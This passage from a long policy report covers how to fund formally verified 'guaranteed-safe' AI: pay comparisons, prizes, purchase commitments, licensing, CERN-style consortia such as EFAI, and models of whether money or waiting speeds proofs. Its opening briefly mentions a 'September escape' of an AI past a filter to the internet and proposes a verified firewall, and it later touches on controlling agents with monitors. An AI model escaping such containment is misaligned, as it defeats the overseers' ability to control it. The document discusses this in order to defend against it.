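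Formal proof could still strengthen one part of the argument. The September escape involved a filter, which is ordinary software with a fairly clear purpose, to block every message except those to approved destinations. Dalrymple told ARIA in 2025 that his leading idea for demonstrating the programme's tools was a formally verified firewall. He had power stations and water systems in mind, but a lab that trains agents needs one just as much. The lab could buy or build one without anyone first modelling the world outside the data centre.

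### What public bodies pay

A funder that preferred to hire its own experts would have to compete with companies that pay many of their staff in shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

| Employer and job | Approximate annual pay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, average employee, 2025 | $1.5m in stock, plus salary |
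| Great Refactor, AI engineer (proposed) | $350,000 to $500,000 |
| Great Refactor, Rust engineer (proposed) | $200,000 |
| US government, top of the standard scale, 2025 | $195,200 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff (advertised) | £65,000 to £145,000 |

ARIA's £59 million would have covered OpenAI's average stock award for about 53 people for one year. A public body cannot match that pay, and a $1 billion programme would be unwise to try. But the average overstates the pay gap for many of the people the programme needs, because a mathematician who designs modelling languages or an engineer who knows power grids rarely has an offer from OpenAI.

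For the few who do, a shared post may be a better offer than a higher salary. Peng's work for both Columbia and Anthropic gave the company access to his group's platform and the group a demonstration it could not have afforded. A programme could pay a university for half of such a person's time, on condition that the tools stay open.

### Ways to direct a company's work

Outside money can also influence what companies' own teams do. A prize is the simplest way, because the funder pays only for success. A prize offered in 1908 for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was worth 100,000 marks, or $1 million to $2 million today. According to Anthropic, people submitted 621 wrong proofs in the first year, and mathematicians had to read them. Lean's Comparator tool would now reject wrong entries at almost no cost. A funder could publish a formal claim about a grid's frequency and voltage and offer $5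 million for a controller proved to satisfy it. But entrants would optimise for that exact claim, so the funder would need to spend a good part of the prize's value on specialists to write it well.

A purchase commitment gives a company a market for a product that does not yet exist. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, on terms they set in advance. Manufacturers began supplying the vaccines a few years later. Governments could promise to buy certified controllers for hospitals or water systems in the same way, which would address the weak demand for proofs after HACMS. The buyer would need an independent test of whether a product qualified, and would have to keep the promise after an election.

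Grants of computing power suit researchers who have a good problem but can't afford a frontier model. Anthropic already offers research credits, along with larger grants that could pay for improvements to Lean or Mathlib. The grants need not be large, since Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days. If each project cost roughly as much as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, $10 million would pay for more than 60. A funder could reserve credits for safety specifications and require recipients to publish them, and Anthropic might match the funder's gift to gain users.

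Open benchmarks may give funders the most influence per dollar. In early 2026 a group of mathematicians set ten research problems under the name First Proof, and OpenAI ran an internal model on all of them (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The results were mixed, and Scientific American reported that the organisers planned a second round with tighter controls. On Lean's leaderboard, the leading prover had solved 45 problems by June 2026, and three months later the leader had solved 264, though the counts may not be strictly comparable because new problems can be added. Companies evidently care about such rankings, so a safety counterpart to DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* could get them to compete on safety problems.

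Governments can go further and attach conditions to a licence. Nobody may run a nuclear power station in Britain without a site licence, and one of its standard conditions requires the operator to produce safety cases. The operator pays for the work, and inspectors who don't depend on the operator's sales decide whether the safety cases are good enough. A similar licence for frontier training would make OpenAI's proposal compulsory and create paying customers for proof tools. It could already require a proof for the filter between an AI in training and the internet, but it could not sensibly require a proof that a general AI is safe, because nobody could supply one.

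## An international consortium: CERN-style proposals for AI

A licence binds companies only in the country that issues it. Some researchers and politicians therefore want governments to develop advanced AI together in a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Dalrymple compared the cost of his world model with that of the laboratory's collider.

### How CERN shares the work

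The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in December 1949. Twelve governments signed CERN's convention in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The first accelerator started in 1957. In 1958 physicists used it to observe a rare decay of a particle called the pion. Theorists had predicted this decay, but earlier experiments had missed it. CERN's first important result therefore came five years after the convention was signed and almost nine years after de Broglie's proposal.

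The governments saved some time by signing an interim agreement in early 1952. It let engineers start designing accelerators before the full convention existed.

Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council, however much it pays. Its share of the budget depends on its national income:

$$s_i = \frac{Y_i}{\sum_j Y_j}$$

Here $Y_i$ is country $i$'s net national income, averaged over several recent years, and the sum covers all members. Germany pays about a fifth. At that share, it would contribute about $40 million a year to a five-year, $1 billion programme. With the formula, members don't have to argue over who pays for each new machine.

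CERN's staff design the accelerators and order most of the parts, while universities and national laboratories build most of each detector. A university group gets money from its own government, promises in a written memorandum to deliver a particular part, and sends people to install and run it. CERN pays less than half of a detector's cost.

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, relies on contributions in kind for the main machine as well. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006 and supply most of the reactor as finished components. Several of them wanted their industries to learn the most advanced techniques, so six members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, and Europe and South Korea divided the nine sections of the vacuum vessel between them. Each member's own agency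 placed the contracts, which left ITER's director with little power over the suppliers.

In 2006 ITER's members expected to switch the reactor on in 2016. Under the schedule its managers proposed in 2024, research would begin in 2034. The pandemic and the difficulty of the engineering explain some of the delay, but some of it came from fitting different suppliers' work together. For example, the edges of several vessel sections were not accurate enough to weld together without repairs. Unlike a parallel bet, a machine divided this way needs every part to arrive. If seven suppliers each have a 90 per cent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven do so is only 48 per cent.

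A consortium for guaranteed-safe AI could avoid some of these problems because its parts would be software. Each country could contribute a model of its own electricity grid, with a formal statement of what the model assumes about neighbouring grids and what it guarantees in return. A proof checker could confirm that each certificate matched its statement before anyone joined the models.

Like a shared Lean library, a consortium works only if everyone uses the same definitions. A small central team would need the authority to settle them, as CERN's staff settle the design of the accelerator.

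### The blueprint for "bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers, but not enough for any one of them to keep up with the United States and China. The blueprint doesn't list members, but the backgrounds of its 29 co-authors suggest who might join. Most work in Europe or Canada, and they include a researcher at a South Korean institute and a former scientific adviser to the Indian government.

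Their case is about sovereignty. A country that relies on American or Chinese models could lose access to them in a dispute, while one that refuses to use them could fall behind economically and militarily. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so it makes sense for countries to share that cost and each pay for their own use.

The partnership would build frontier models with general abilities in reasoning and planning. It would have a few core research centres, fewer than it has members, and would link computers in several countries. Member states would oversee appointed leaders who could make decisions quickly. Countries could contribute money, computing, data or staff. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

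Abecassis and colleagues project what the leading developers will be spending on each training run and each new computing cluster.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading computing cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of a run grows 2.4-fold each year and that of a cluster 1.9-fold. The two rows overlap because the cost of a run includes a share of its hardware, and neither row includes researchers' pay. The projections are uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. They give no total budget or founding date but think countries must act quickly, before the price of entry rises further.

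The blueprint also argues that a partnership can get close to the frontier without matching American spending, citing DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that did well with less. That may be true, but the blueprint is too optimistic about both staff and computers. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China, but this includes anyone who comes from such a country, even if they now work in California and have no wish to leave.

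The blueprint also depends on having five European "gigafactories" ready by 2027. These are computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each. The European Commission did not invite bids for them until July 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), and the first may open in mid-2028.

Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who helped to explain the Open Agency plan, co-wrote the blueprint. It links to LawZero and to ARIA's programme, so its authors clearly know about guaranteed-safe AI. Yet the blueprint allocates no money to guaranteed-safe AI, and nearly all the costs it discusses are for general AI capability. It does argue that industries such as healthcare need AI they can rely on, and that bridge powers could supply it. But a company could try to meet that demand with better testing, so the argument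 doesn't commit the partnership to proofs.

### A €30 billion plan

In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a European version with a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, or roughly €10 billion to €12 billion a year. It would have one centre where researchers work together and between one and five separate computing centres.

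The whole sum is for access to competitive computers. Employing 1,000 researchers at €325,000 each would cost €325 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the annual budget.

Juijn and colleagues are more explicit about safety than Abecassis and colleagues. They make trustworthy AI the institution's core mission and would pursue it through several competing lines of research, one of which could be guaranteed-safe AI. Their summary does not divide the money among these lines. Three per cent of the lower figure would be €900 million, about enough for a $1 billion programme on guaranteed-safe AI. Somebody would have to reserve that money before the builders of general models claimed it.

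### What governments decided in 2026

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission's support. The French president's office puts the initiative's first-phase resources at more than €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, are to provide €800 million over five years. Some of that will be computing time and engineering help, and nobody has announced how much will be cash.

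The seven countries are also considering providing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years, enough to run about 11,400 processors continuously. That is six times the earlier estimate for LawZero. The roughly €1 billion for the whole first phase is less than half of what Abecassis and colleagues expect one leading training run to cost in 2027.

A public consortium would hold the countries' computing time and own the laboratory, a non-profit company that would hire researchers and choose projects. Because the consortium would be formed under existing EU law, the countries would not need to negotiate a new treaty, although each would still have to approve its own participation.

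EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative. France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch that initiative in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. If EFAI did grow out of it, the launch was at least eight months late. The laboratory is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027 and still needs a director.

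EFAI's announced research topics include "world models", meaning models that learn to predict, for instance, how a scene changes after a robot acts. Such a model might help people write the different kind of world model that a verifier needs, but it would not replace it.

EFAI has not announced any funding for guaranteed-safe methods. Its director will set the first programmes, so a safety funder has a few months to offer to pay for one.

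The gigafactories involve much more money. Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro* reports that the Commission hopes for more than €30 billion of investment, up to €10 billion of it public. The Commission's share is half of the public money, about €5 billion, but it can commit only about €1 billion under its current budget. The rest of its share depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are still negotiating.

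By the end of July, 18 of the EU's 27 governments had promised a total of about €3 billion, according to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government had said in March that it had no room in its budget for the required commitments. In December it joined EFAI, which asks governments for time on public computers. Contributions in kind can make it much easier for a finance ministry to agree, though they may have caused trouble at ITER.

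The Commission has also given computing time to a single project. *Sovereign Compute*, by aicentral, reports that in June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open language model covering all 24 official EU languages. EUROPA can use up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. EUROPA's mandate is general capability, and the gigafactories are for general computing. Neither decision is known to reserve anything for guaranteed-safe methods.

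### Scientific agreement without a budget

The *Singapore Consensus* has the opposite problem. It came out of an April 2025 conference attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. Contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several governments' AI safety institutes. The document lists "guaranteed safety by design" among the shared research priorities.

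The document describes three approaches. The first is to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as verified code. The document's example is a physicist, who can write a program to steer a rocket but not one for how they recognise their mother. The second is to build world models with formal guarantees, and the third is to assemble large systems from smaller verified parts, starting with the hardware.

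This agreement has some value because the contributors include people from rival companies and countries. They also name some kinds of verification as areas where competitors could gain by co-operating, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. But the document sets no budget for the items it lists, and guaranteed safety by design is only one of six headings in its chapter on building AI systems. Contributors took part as individuals and could support research on the approach without expecting it to succeed.

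The funded consortia do not include the United States or China, where the frontier labs are, and the agreement that includes Americans and Chinese has no funding.

### Who may decide what is safe

The best reason to form a consortium is to choose safety specifications. Most of continental Europe, including Portugal, shares one synchronised electricity grid, so a controller in one country can affect customers in another. A French regulator has no obvious right to decide what risk of a blackout the Portuguese should accept. A council on which each country has a vote could decide, and its members could answer to their own parliaments.

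The case is even stronger for a powerful general AI, whose failures could harm people everywhere, but a specification chosen by Europeans and Canadians would not bind an American lab. Europeans and Canadians could refuse to buy or license products that did not meet the specification, which would give the lab some reason to comply.

Legitimacy also takes time. Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid the long search for consensus that slowed earlier international projects, and the Centre for Future Generations gives similar advice. They are right about research management, where a director should be able to drop a failing project without approval from seven ministries. But a council that rushed the choice of an acceptable probability of death or injury would lose its legitimacy, which is the main advantage of having a council. A consortium could leave research to the director and reserve specifications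 for member states.

A treaty organisation is slow to set up and slow to produce results. If governments began negotiating in January 2027 and moved at CERN's pace, their convention would come into force in late 2031 and the first important result would come around 2035. The Open Agency roadmap put its consortium in 2029, and Ammann now thinks timely agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

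How easily a consortium can recruit depends on the work it wants done. A treaty can exempt staff from national income tax on their salaries, as at CERN, which an ordinary grant cannot do. Juijn and colleagues report that 71 per cent of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there, while more than 13 per cent leave for the United States. They suspect that the very best are more likely to leave. That would seriously handicap a consortium building frontier models, but it would matter less to one working on the theory of guaranteed-safe AI, since ARIA found many of its specialists at European universities.

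A consortium has no product to protect, so it can publish its models and libraries, and its members have good reason to share the cost of definitions they all need. But governments expect contracts and jobs in return for their contributions, which encourages them to divide the work among themselves, as ITER's members did.

Supporters of the European plans also promise independence from American and Chinese AI, so ministers will judge the plans mainly by how capable the models are. A verification team inside such a laboratory could lose its computing time whenever a new model fell behind schedule, much as OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI lost out to products. A successful laboratory would also add another player to Dalrymple's game, and every extra player makes an agreement to hold back harder to reach. Abecassis and colleagues expect a responsible newcomer to push rivals to behave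 better, because the best researchers would want to work there. This could happen, but several companies have begun with similar hopes and then joined the race.

### Co-operation without a treaty

Governments can fund the same research without founding a new institution, as Canada and Germany agreed to do for LawZero. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million call for research whose backers included Canada's safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. Each funder can pay researchers in its own country under its own rules, provided all the funders share technical goals and judge proposals together.

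Five governments might each put $20 million a year towards a co-funded call for guaranteed-safe AI. A common office of 15 people at $300,000 each would cost $4.5 million, less than 5 per cent of the total. The office would maintain shared definitions and reject contributions that did not fit them.

Shared repositories are even cheaper, and people in different countries already contribute to Mathlib without any agreement between governments. Funders of a joint call could require every grantee to follow the genome project's 24-hour release rule.

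A third possibility is to link national institutes. Nine countries and the European Commission formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, and members have since tested models together. They could also check one another's certificates and specifications, which depends more on staff than on facilities.

The EU's RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science, is a larger network of this kind. It has €107 million from the EU's research budget, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. It is meant to help scientists use AI, so work on guaranteed-safe methods would qualify for its funding only indirectly, perhaps through formal models of biology.

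Critics consider such networks a poor substitute. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, calls for "a pan-European research centre". Unlike a collider, a library of proofs does not have to be in one place. A single site helps people who need to talk every day, who may include the few theorists designing a common modelling language, but they could meet at an existing university for a few months each year.

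Lighter arrangements are also easier to leave. A new government can let a research call lapse, whereas leaving a treaty organisation requires formal notice and usually embarrasses ministers. Easy exit is tolerable for a five-year project, but not for a specification that hospitals and grids in several countries will depend on for decades, because somebody must have lasting authority to revise it. Governments could follow the example of CERN's interim agreement and begin with a short memorandum and a joint call in 2027, then negotiate permanent voting rules while researchers learn which specifications they can write.

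## Whether more money would bring the result sooner

A joint call in 2027 could start research years before a treaty organisation did. Whether doubling the call's budget would bring a result sooner depends on what is holding the work up. Money helps when a team is waiting for staff, processors or an experiment that somebody could have run earlier. It helps much less when everyone is waiting for a regulator, or when the only people who can take the next step are already busy.

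### How money buys time

Economists have studied the trade-off between time and cost since the Cold War, at first in weapons programmes. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, gives three main ways to finish a research project sooner: add talented people, start later stages before earlier ones have produced all their results, or try several approaches at once. Each raises the cost, because the extra people achieve less per head, the later stages begin with poorer information, and some parallel approaches turn out to be unnecessary.

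An example from 1961 by another economist, Richard Nelson, shows how quickly the cost rises. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds $n$ prototypes at once and develops one of the best, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

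$$10n + 50(1-0.6^n) + 100(0.6^n)$$

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months |
| One prototype | $90m | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88m | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months |
| Five at once | $103.9m | 42.3 months |

Building two prototypes instead of one saves both time and money, because the second makes an expensive mistake less likely. Further prototypes save time but cost more for each month saved, about $650,000 for the third and about $3.2 million for the fourth and fifth. However many are built, the total can't fall below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing and then 20 months of development.

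Researchers often face many more options with much lower odds. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) considers 60 approaches that each have a 5 per cent chance of success, which gives about a 95 per cent chance that at least one works. A funder in a great hurry would pay for all 60 at once. If it paid for 30 first, and for the rest only if those all failed, it would pay for about 36 on average, and the average time would rise by only a fifth of a round. A crash programme could fund rival modelling languages in two rounds like this and lose very little speed. It would also learn something from the first round, a benefit not included in the calculation.

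Scherer warns that parallel teams inside one organisation tend to pursue whatever approach its leaders favour, which is a good reason to fund different approaches at several institutions. Choosing between approaches early can also be a mistake. Scherer notes that experts' ranking of the rival methods of making fuel for the atomic bomb changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Abernathy and Rosenbloom's *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969) describes managers who keep two or more approaches going until one is clearly better.

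Guaranteed-safe AI has a minimum time too. Suppose a certified controller for a real grid needs four years of steps that have to follow one another: three to agree on a specification and one to run the controller under observation. Suppose it also needs six years of work that an ordinary team could divide among more people. A team $n$ times as large would then take

$$T(n) = 4 + \frac{6}{n} \text{ years}$$

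Doubling the team would cut the time from ten years to seven, and doubling it again would cut it to five and a half. A team ten times the original size would still need more than four and a half years. These estimates rest on assumed inputs, and the formula overstates the benefit of a bigger team because it treats output as proportional to the number of people.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that extra staff often do not speed up a project. Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 190 for a group of 20 and 61,075 for a group of 350.

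Most of those pairs never need to talk if managers divide the work well. A proof checker helps by letting one team prove a theorem while another uses it, without either reading the other's proofs, but the two teams must first agree on the theorem's statement. AI agents have similar trouble co-ordinating, as Anthropic's did when working on Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What $1 billion buys in people

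Take a programme of $1 billion over five years that spends 70 per cent of its money on staff, at $400,000 a year each. It could employ

$$\frac{0.7 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{5 \times 400{,}000} = 350 \text{ people}$$

The 70 per cent is the share the Institute for Progress assumed for expert staff in the Great Refactor. The $400,000 is only an illustration and is somewhat above the average cost of the Great Refactor's staff.

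The programme would need 350 people, more than 17 times the Lean FRO's staff of 20. That is at least 7 per cent of the world's formal-methods experts, as estimated in 2006. Even if the number of experts has doubled since, many of them have never used Lean, and start-ups and frontier labs want to hire the same people. If the supply barely grows in the short run, much of the extra money will go into higher salaries. At $600,000 each, the same budget would employ only 233 people instead of 350.

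Many of the 350 would be grid engineers, doctors or mathematicians, who are easier to find than proof specialists but would still need training. If each experienced person can train one newcomer a year, an organisation can double in size annually. Starting from 20 people, it would employ 40 in the second year and 320 in the fifth, and over the five years would spend about $250 million of the $700 million staff budget. Five organisations that each started with 20 could reach 350 between them in the third year and spend about $540 million over the same five years. Several organisations could spend the money much faster than one, though they would also have more definitions to reconcile.

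### When it pays to wait

Proof is unusual among research costs because its price may be falling very fast. If the cost of a given proof halves every $h$ months, a funder who waits $m$ months before buying it saves a fraction

$$1 - 2^{-m/h}$$

of the bill. Assume a bill of $1 billion at today's prices. At the rate the seL4 team estimated for a second hand-verified kernel, that would pay for proofs of about 8 million lines of code.

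| Time for the cost to halve | Bill now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1bn | $250m | $63m | $16m |
| 12 months | $1bn | $500m | $250m | $125m |
| 24 months | $1bn | $707m | $500m | $354m |

Nobody has measured $h$ for safety work. If $h = 12$, waiting three years saves 87.5 per cent, which by itself would seem to strongly favour postponing all work until 2030.

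But a proof needs a specification. We assume that writing the specifications and world models takes three years and costs $50 million a year. We also assume that neither figure falls, because most of the work is measuring machines, interviewing the people who run them and getting agreement. Once the specifications are ready, we assume the proofs take a year and cost whatever proofs cost on the day that work starts.

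| Plan | Proof bill | Specifications | Total | Finished after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start both now, proving from drafts | $1,000m | $150m | $1,150m | 3 years at best |
| Specify now, prove when ready | $125m | $150m | $275m | 4 years |
| Specify now, then wait another year to prove | $63m | $150m | $213m | 5 years |
| Wait 3 years before starting anything | $16m | $150m | $166m | 7 years |

Moving from the second plan to the first costs $875 million and brings the result at most one year sooner, which works out to $73 million for each month gained if the full year is saved. The gain may be smaller, since changes to the drafts would spoil some of the proofs. Moving from the second plan to the last saves $109 million but delays the result by three years, a saving of only $3 million for each month of delay.

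The best plan depends on the value of finishing a month sooner. As Scherer points out, the cost of a delay is the benefit people would have had in the meantime. A 1 per cent saving on balancing Britain's grid would be worth about £6 million ($8 million) a month. This application alone would justify starting on specifications now and buying the proofs as soon as the specifications were ready, but not paying for proofs based on drafts.

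On these assumptions, a programme should begin with work that will not get cheaper and work that other tasks depend on. That includes the theory behind a common modelling language, measurements of real grids and hospitals, draft specifications, and talks with the owners and regulators whose consent a demonstration needs. Writing proofs in bulk and training a special model to write them can wait. The Institute for Progress likewise sees little sense in spending heavily on complex code-translation tools for jobs that general AI will probably learn to do anyway. ARIA cancelled its £18 million funding call for the same reason.

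AI has also reduced the work involved in starting some proofs before their specifications are final. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes agents that write proofs about liblzma, a compression library on which many other programs depend, and repair them when something changes. A person must approve every change to a specification, and the agents then update all the proofs that depend on it. With help like this, a team could prove a few important theorems from draft specifications, mainly to find mistakes in the drafts.

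### What automation did for Rust

A contest to verify Rust's standard library offers a partial test of this model. Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, launched it in November 2024. The library provides ready-made functions on which most Rust programs rely. About 7,500 of them are marked "unsafe", which means the compiler leaves some operations to the programmer's judgement. The organisers publish challenges and pay for solutions. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort* (Le Blanc and Lam, 2025) lists a reward of $10,000 for several of the challenges.

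Most contributors use Kani, a tool that checks a function on symbolic inputs, which stand for every possible value at once. Someone must first write a proof harness, a short piece of code that specifies which function to call and with what inputs. In the first fifteen or sixteen months, people wrote 725 Kani harnesses for a library of about 34,000 functions. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* that the supply of new hand-written specifications levelled off around October 2025.

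Amazon's engineers then built Autoharness, a compiler tool that generates harnesses automatically without AI. It produced 16,748, and Kani checked 11,970 of them successfully, more than 16 times the number that people had written. A funder who had paid people to write those harnesses in 2025 would have paid for work that was automated within a year.

However, people produced most of the strongest results. A function contract is a small specification that states what must be true before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. Kani has checked 989 functions against full contracts, 694 of them with hand-written harnesses. Autoharness added the other 295, an increase of about 43 per cent. Most of Autoharness's other proofs establish only that a function avoids certain memory errors. That requirement is the same for every function, so nobody had to write it separately for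 each one.

The waiting model assumes roughly this division. Cook and colleagues have tried using language models to turn programmers' safety comments into contracts, but people still have to review the results.

Some of the other delays would have happened even with more prize money. Cook and colleagues write that they allowed far too little time to reach agreement within the Rust community. Even simple technical changes stalled when the organisers had not consulted the right people early, and legal agreements with outside institutions took months. Nobody has yet produced an accepted solution to either of the two challenges about code that runs several tasks at once.

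The contest also suggests that a programme that wants 350 people may struggle to recruit them. According to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026), the contest has attracted at least 21 outside contributors from four institutions. The prizes were small, though. If all 29 challenges paid $10,000, the total would be less than the cost of employing one member of the programme's staff for a year.

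### What AI-assisted proofs cost in 2026

Autoharness shows what conventional automation can do. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a more direct test of AI. The program WireGuard creates encrypted connections between computers. About 1,200 lines of code in the Linux kernel carry out its handshake, in which two machines agree on their keys. A centre at RAND, an American research institute, is paying two companies to try to verify those lines. Galois is using established tools in Rocq, and Math Inc. is using newer ones in Lean. At the seL4 team's rates, the job would take one to three person-years by hand, but the companies are aiming for days or weeks. If they fail, they will document exactly where the tools or the AI got stuck.

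High Voltage has no publicly known result, so it does not yet help to estimate $h$. Its design is still worth copying. A funder could pay for a similar test every year, on new code of similar difficulty, and base its spending on the measured fall in cost.

Other projects have produced results but few prices.

| Project | Size | Known time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems | 353 attempts | A few hundred dollars of computing each |
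| Checker for the Move language | – | 27 working days |
| CompCert, moved into Lean | – | 6 weeks |
| Signal's core encryption | 6.5 million lines of Lean | 4 weeks |
| Microsoft's SymCrypt | 16,700 lines of Rust | – |
| liblzma decoder | 22 function proofs | – |
| WireGuard handshake | 1,200 lines of C | No known result |

A dash marks a missing figure.

Google would not reveal what the Signal proof cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). DeepMind did the work free of charge, as research, and its team had a head start because others had already verified smaller parts of the code. The four weeks are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital would have to pay for a similar proof. Google has not said whether it will sell such a service.

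The Move project gives the only direct comparison with work by hand. AI made the work about four or five times faster, going by the Lean FRO's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. If working by hand was still the best method two years earlier, the time halved roughly every 11 months, close to the model's 12. This is weak support for the model because it rests on one project and a guess about the time without AI, and it leaves out the cost of the AI.

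SymCrypt, a library of encryption code, is a better guide to what stays expensive. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote the proofs on their own. The finished work has 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 for each line of Rust. Agents also helped turn the published encryption standards into formal specifications, but experts still had to design and review these. The model's assumption that specifications never get cheaper is therefore slightly too pessimistic.

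The earlier example may overstate the share of the bill that proofs take up. The Signal team spent most of its effort on specifications. Suppose specifications made up $600 million of a $1 billion job and proofs the other $400 million. Waiting three years to buy the proofs would then save $350 million, or 35 per cent of the total, compared with 76 per cent in the earlier example, and the saving would reach only 40 per cent even if the proofs became free.

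Progress on encryption and mathematics may also be a poor guide to progress on other software. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify code is significantly harder than training it to prove theorems, because software is messier. The start-up &Truth, co-founded by the Stanford computer scientist Clark Barrett, hopes to verify in hours or days what takes experts years. If it succeeds, $h$ will have been much shorter than 12 months. If messy software stays hard to verify, a funder could wait three years for a price drop that never happens, which is another reason to measure the price every year.

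### What waiting gives up

In the model, proofs get cheaper whatever the funder does, but the Rust contest suggests otherwise. Amazon's engineers built Autoharness because they had seen in the manual work where people got stuck. The hand-written contracts also persuaded the Rust language team to accept contracts as an experimental feature. If everyone had waited for automation, it might have come later and had less existing work to build on.

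A more important objection is that waiting gives up influence over how companies build frontier systems. Dalrymple wants labs to train their models on ARIA's open tools, but a toolkit released in 2030 cannot affect a model trained in 2027. If companies spend the next three years building systems that control their agents with monitors and tests alone, they will also have to redesign those working systems to require proof certificates.

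This influence is uncertain, because a lab could train its models on the free tools and never put a certificate into a product. Practice at formal proof probably also makes a model better at programming and other reasoning, which could lead to dangerous AI sooner.

Even so, a funder would not need much confidence in the argument to act on it. In the model, waiting three years to start anything saves only $109 million compared with starting the specifications now. Suppose an early start made it ten percentage points more likely that a major lab would build its systems to accept certificates. Starting early would be worth the extra cost to anyone who valued that outcome at more than $1.1 billion.

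The argument applies to open tools, published specifications and a few finished examples that show a lab what a good certificate looks like. It is much weaker for buying millions of lines of proof in 2027, because a lab with the tools and specifications could get its own models to write the rest.
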